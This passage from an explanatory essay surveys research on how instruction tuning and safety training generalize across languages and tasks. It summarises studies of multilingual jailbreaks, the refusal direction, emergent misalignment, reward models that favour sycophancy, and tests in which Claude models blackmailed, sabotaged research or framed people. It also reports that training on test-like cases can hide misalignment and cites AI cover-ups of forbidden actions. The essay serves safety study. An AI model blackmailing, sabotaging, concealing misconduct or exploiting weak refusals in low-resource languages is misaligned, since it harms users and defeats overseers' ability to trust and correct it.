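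Training in almost any language improved results in all the others. Adding a second language to the English training data raised median accuracy in languages absent from that data by 3.4 percentage points for tool calls and 1.6 for mathematics. In the added language itself, the gains were 9.3 and 8.4 points. Accuracy in English rose slightly too. The two-language models also trained on twice as many examples, although the second half was a translation of the first.

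Models tuned on six or nine languages did as well in a widely used language outside that set as models tuned on English and that language. This was less reliable for Bengali and Swahili, which have much less training text. For those two, even models tuned on nine other languages matched models tuned on English and the target language in only 62.5% of cases.

The pattern therefore still holds on newer models, though Dhaliwal and colleagues tested much narrower tasks than InstructGPT's. A mathematics answer counted as correct if the final number was right, and the names of the tools were always in English. A model that explained everything in English would have scored just as well, so these results provide little evidence about language confusion.

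### Code

The equivalent experiment for code would remove all code from the fine-tuning data, test the model on a large set of questions about programs, and compare it with a well-prompted base model. The comparison is needed because GPT-3 already answered OpenAI's question about the binomial function about half the time. The closest published evidence tests the reverse, whether training on code carries over to ordinary English. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only 374 short requests for Python code and the matching programs. The model then answered general questions, such as how the US states got their names, in ordinary English. An AI judge preferred its answers to those of a normally instruction-tuned Llama 2 in 16.9% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the base model.

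Transfer from code to conversation differs from transfer from conversation to code, so the code half of OpenAI's finding is less tested. It may also need less explaining, because a question about a program is usually asked and answered in English, even though the subject is unusual.

None of the data labellers were programmers, according to *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022), an account of a talk by Long Ouyang, the InstructGPT paper's lead author. That makes the result on code more impressive, although the fine-tuning data did include some code.

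### Should anyone have been surprised?

When Leike asked publicly why InstructGPT followed instructions in other languages, some people replied that there was little to explain, just as it wouldn't be surprising if an AI taught to drive red cars could also drive blue ones. They argued that if a model can already read and write German, the only sensible way for it to extend "follow instructions in English" is to follow instructions in general. Others answered that people can expect something without knowing how it happens, as people in prehistory would have expected lightning to start fires.

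The later experiments suggest that the first group was half right. Once a model knows a language, instruction following does tend to carry over to it. But almost all the prompts and answers in the training data were in English, so a model could learn either "do what the prompt asks" or "do what the prompt asks, in English" and fit the data almost equally well. InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Llama 3 often behaved as if they had learned the second. The maze experiment with the yellow gem involved the same kind of ambiguity.

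### Variety in the training data

Andresen quotes Ouyang as suspecting that the generalization "just comes from the diversity of different use cases" among OpenAI's customers. If so, transfer should fail mainly on kinds of tasks missing from the data, whatever the language. InstructGPT's trouble with false premises fits this explanation. But the model also answered a Swedish request for a story in English, which doesn't fit, because requests for stories were common in the data.

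Kew and colleagues tested whether real conversations in Spanish or Russian help because they contain new kinds of request. They replaced those conversations with translations of the English examples they already had, and the gains were about the same. More languages therefore helped even without more variety in the tasks. However, the experiment did not vary the range of tasks in the English data, which is the variety Ouyang had in mind.

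Models can learn a fair amount of instruction following without varied training examples. Hewitt and colleagues trained models on poems alone or mathematics problems alone, and their responses were preferred over the normally tuned model's in 22.9% and 23.7% of cases, respectively. Equal quality would give 50%, so a broader set of examples still helps.

### Shared representations

Another explanation is that a language model handles meaning in much the same way in every language. Fine-tuning on English would then change processing that the model also uses for French prompts.

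Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, have found a good deal of support for this. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) breaks a model's activity into features and traces how they affect one another from layer to layer. Equivalent questions in different languages passed through shared features in the middle of the network, and a small set of language-specific features near the end largely determined the output language. The researchers also trained models on different mixtures of languages and found that the models shared features across languages even when English did not dominate the training data.

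This would explain the Swedish sample. The model would have processed the request correctly and composed a story in the shared middle layers, then gone wrong at the stage that selects the language. The explanation also predicts failures in languages the model has learned too poorly to map onto the shared features. Greek, Hindi and Icelandic in Llama 2 may be examples.

The division is probably not so clean. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) places these features everywhere in the model, whereas most earlier work had placed them mainly in the first and last layers. The methods for finding features also have problems. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites findings that such methods turn up apparently meaningful features even in untrained models, and different features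 from one training run to the next. Evidence that a model shares features between languages also doesn't show that instruction tuning acts mainly on the shared ones.

### What the base model can nearly do already

The remaining explanation is that fine-tuning hardly teaches instruction following, because the base model is already close to doing it. Hewitt and colleagues make the strongest case for this. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,030 good answers with the instructions deleted, so nothing in the data showed which answer belonged to which request. The judge still preferred this model to the normally tuned one 43.3% of the time. The result for OLMo was nearly the same (43.7%), which matters because its developers had not deliberately put any instruction data into its original training.

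The researchers also tested whether the base model could already match answers to instructions. Given an instruction, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to a different instruction's answer 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than after instruction tuning (77.4%). The base model apparently fails to answer because other continuations, such as more instructions, are even more probable.

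They even got the base model to follow instructions without any training, by adjusting its word probabilities with three handwritten rules. One made the answer more likely to end as it grew longer, one discouraged repetition, and one raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 particular words. This version was preferred 24.4% of the time, about as often as the best of the models trained on a single task.

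These experiments were in English, but the idea extends easily to French. GPT-3 had read French questions followed by French answers, so a small push towards answering might have been enough. This also fits the finding that five worked examples corrected Command R Base's choice of language without any training. The explanation can also account for language confusion. If fine-tuning makes typical answers more probable, and nearly all of those answers are in English, it also makes English more probable.

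On this view, transfer should fail where a base model does badly even with good prompting, which a developer could check before fine-tuning. It should also fail when the training data is so rigid that it overrides the model's other behavior. The only narrow dataset in the study that did not produce instruction following was a collection of chess games. The model tuned on it output chess moves when asked about the names of the US states.

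The other narrow datasets had a less obvious effect. The model trained only on poems did not answer in verse when asked about other subjects, and the one trained on mathematics wrote like a mathematics textbook mainly when the question resembled its training problems. The general habit of answering carried over to unfamiliar prompts, although nobody had set out to teach it. Most of the specific behaviour in the training data appeared mainly on prompts similar to the training prompts.

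## Do refusals and other safety behaviours carry over in the same way?

Safety training in English can carry over to other languages, in some experiments very well. But refusals carry over less dependably than instruction following, especially to languages with little training text. InstructGPT offers little evidence on this because OpenAI had not trained it to refuse harmful requests.

### What InstructGPT had learned

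InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests because of how OpenAI collected its training data. In training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helping the user over avoiding harm when the two conflicted. In the final evaluations, they had labellers prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness instead, since this was what the researchers "really care about".

The researchers left refusals for later versions because whether a text does harm depends on how someone uses it. A customer might, for example, want toxic text to train a filter against it. Early in the project, labellers judged whether each answer was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it took too much guesswork.

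The toxicity tests suggest that InstructGPT learned to follow instructions rather than to avoid toxic text. The researchers gave it openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text fragments for testing toxic continuations, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of its output from 0 to 1. When the prompt also asked for respectful text, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for biased text, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3, scoring 0.400 against 0.285.

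Truthfulness is a partial exception. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, without being told to be truthful. When it had to stick to a text in the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So the training taught it more than how to follow instructions. But Ouyang and colleagues saw only instruction-following carry over to French. They did not test truthfulness in French, and a story about a time-travelling frog can't reveal much about it.

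### Leike's contrast with refusals

By 2023 OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, such as those for help with crimes. Leike told Filan that he could not explain why refusals carried over less well than instruction following, and gave the example of users who tricked the model into helping anyway.

Leike was talking about tricks rather than other languages, so the two cases aren't quite comparable. Many people were searching for prompts that would make ChatGPT's refusals fail, whereas nobody was trying to stop InstructGPT from summarizing a German text. A behaviour that holds on 99% of prompts will seem reliable to an ordinary user but not to someone searching for the other 1%.

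Still, there are reasons to expect refusals to carry over less reliably than instruction following. Following instructions is the right response to almost every prompt, and a base model is already close to doing it. Refusing is an exception that requires the model to recognize a harmful request and override its usual response. If it fails to recognize the harm in an unfamiliar prompt, it follows the instruction. On this account, good generalization of instruction following makes failed refusals worse, because the model does the harmful task competently.

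### English training that reduces toxicity elsewhere

The clearest evidence for transfer comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024). The researchers trained multilingual models on pairs of toxic and non-toxic English texts using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the non-toxic text in each pair more probable relative to the toxic one without a separate reward model. They then had the models continue prompts in other languages. For mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the probability of a toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages. Larger models, including Llama 3, also became less toxic in languages other than English.

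The study attributes this transfer to some of mGPT's neurons, which respond to prompts in many languages and promote toxic words in many languages. Training that suppresses these neurons in English therefore suppresses them in other languages too. If so, transfer should be better between languages that the model represents in similar ways. The researchers tested this by measuring how well a model's internal activity could be used to match a sentence to its translation. English training reduced toxicity more in languages whose sentences could be matched more accurately to their English translations.

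This is a cleaner experiment than OpenAI's because the safety training was entirely in English. But continuing a text politely is different from refusing a request. The model doesn't have to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because mild language is nearly always acceptable. The toxicity classifier also limited the researchers to languages with a fair amount of data, and they did not examine culture-specific insults, which a model trained in English seems most likely to miss.

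### Do languages share one mechanism for refusing?

Refusals also appear to depend on shared mechanisms. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. According to *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), researchers find this direction by comparing the model's average activity on harmful prompts with that on harmless ones.

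*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether the refusal direction is the same across languages. The researchers used harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages, translated from English. Intervening on the direction taken from English controlled refusals in the other languages almost perfectly. Directions taken from three other languages, chosen from different families and scripts, also transferred well.

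The title limits the finding to "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses most harmful prompts. When a model refuses in two such languages, it does so in much the same way. This isn't evidence that training in English produced the refusals in both, because the developers of the tested models may have included safety data in several languages.

The same study suggests why refusals can fail even though the mechanism is shared. In languages where protection is weaker, the model's activity separates harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly. The model can still refuse, but it less often identifies the prompts it should refuse. InstructGPT failed differently when it answered the Swedish prompt in English, because it had interpreted the request correctly.

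### Weaker protection where training text is scarce

Evaluations of whole systems found the gap that this account predicts. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in languages with much, moderate and little training text. When users asked in their own language without trying to trick the model, harmful answers were about three times as likely in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. Those models are old, so the ratio is a poor guide to current ones.

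Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, asked whether more safety training would close the gap. They found that in languages with little training text, models gave unsafe answers much more often, but also more irrelevant ones, which limits the harm somewhat. They then fine-tuned a model on examples of helpful and harmless behaviour translated into various languages. This worked in languages the model knew well but brought little improvement in the others, even when the safety data was in those languages. They concluded that the main obstacle lay in the original training on text.

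That result makes it hard to blame poor generalization alone. If direct training in a language barely helps, the model probably doesn't know the language well enough to learn the distinction in it. Llama 2's poor answers to ordinary instructions in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic probably had a similar cause. Nonsense answers to harmless questions are easy to spot, but a developer who doesn't read the language may not notice that refusals have stopped working.

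Carrying English refusals over perfectly to other languages would not be ideal either. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* notes that what deserves a refusal varies with culture, law and language. A request to write a story, by contrast, means much the same everywhere.

### Do models learn to follow instructions at all?

InstructGPT's success in French could not show whether it had learned to follow instructions or only to produce what raters like. Clymer and colleagues studied a similar question in *Generalization Analogies* (2023). They trained reward models to prefer answers that followed the instruction, then tested them on 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. In some, the questions were harder or in a different format. In others, a feature that had accompanied instruction-following in training no longer did.

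The reward models did not learn by default to judge whether an answer followed the instruction. They tended to favour answers that sounded like typical internet text, even when those answers did not follow the instruction. Techniques that read a model's internal activity generalized better than ordinary fine-tuning, but still often failed to distinguish instruction following from similar behaviour.

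The researchers collected the 15 hardest shifts into a benchmark called GENIES. In one, the reward model is trained on general instructions and exam questions, then tested on answers in Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.15 on this shift (higher is better), and a random baseline scored −0.21. So the reward model's training carried over to another language fairly well, as InstructGPT's did. When the researchers used the same training data but tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), ordinary fine-tuning scored −0.10, while a technique that looks for a relevant direction in the model's activity scored 0.41. The model evidently contained information that would have helped it mark down sycophantic answers, but fine-tuning did not teach it to use that information.

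The interpretability techniques' advantage is less impressive on the benchmark as a whole. Mass-mean shift, one of these techniques, averaged 0.15 over the 15 shifts, compared with 0.08 for ordinary fine-tuning. Nearly two thirds of that lead comes from a single shift, from short answers to long ones. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.0 there and the random baseline scored 0.52, as one would expect if fine-tuning had taught the reward model to prefer short answers. Any method that didn't teach the model this preference would look good by comparison.

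These were small models by today's standards, and a reward model differs from the language model it is used to train. But newer work on language models also finds that fine-tuning data alone doesn't determine what a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a round of training before alignment fine-tuning, using synthetic documents that discussed a specification of how the model should behave. Two models given identical fine-tuning could then end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

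### Broad generalization can also do harm

Bad behaviour can also spread to inputs that nobody supervised. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without saying so. None of the examples discussed ethics or AI.

The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave people or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

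The control experiments help explain this result. Models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. Since the code was equally flawed with or without that request, the original insecure-code models had apparently generalized something like a willingness to harm an unsuspecting user, rather than bad programming. They still refused harmful requests far more often than a model fine-tuned to accept them, so their refusals had changed partly independently of their other safety behaviours.

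In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments with narrow datasets, the general habit of answering spread to other tasks, but the style mostly did not. In the insecure-code experiment, a harmful disposition also spread. Nobody has a reliable rule for predicting which features of a dataset will stay confined to the task it covers, which is a problem for anyone who relies on InstructGPT's kind of generalization. A few thousand bad examples that slip into the training data might affect much more than the task they came from.

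### Which safety training carries over?

Anthropic ran into the problem of coverage when it moved from chatbots to agents, which use software tools and act with some independence. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people or sabotaged work in fictional tests. They think the main cause was a gap in safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of conversations without tools. That training had worked well enough for chat, but they suggest that in an agent's situation the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave in such stories. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

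The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The researchers compared several versions of this with a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The last column shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
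|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on examples of correct behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Examples that included good reasons worked much better. The advice data worked as well as the best of these with about 1/28 of the text, even though it contained no tools and no decisions for the AI itself to make. The model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour.

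This result is closer to what OpenAI hoped for than the French story was, because restraint carried over rather than obedience. The result also depended heavily on details of the data. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and act. When the researchers skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

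Training on non-conversational text also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool definitions to ordinary safety conversations gave a smaller improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

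However, a model can do well on a test even if its training has not carried over to other situations. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on situations like those in a test can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A similar mistake with languages would be to add French safety examples, test in French, and conclude that refusals work in every language.

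OpenAI has reported similar success with reinforcement learning. Rewarding traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction in realistic scenarios improved results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results with their own data on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, but the gains were much weaker on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough to improve those models and that the newer ones had less room for improvement. If so, the smaller gains aren't necessarily failures to generalize, but a result on one model still can't be assumed to hold for others.

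Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which focuses on the methods that worked best and measures them on a limited set of tests. Although Anthropic had used those methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, Lindsey lists cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other AI systems.
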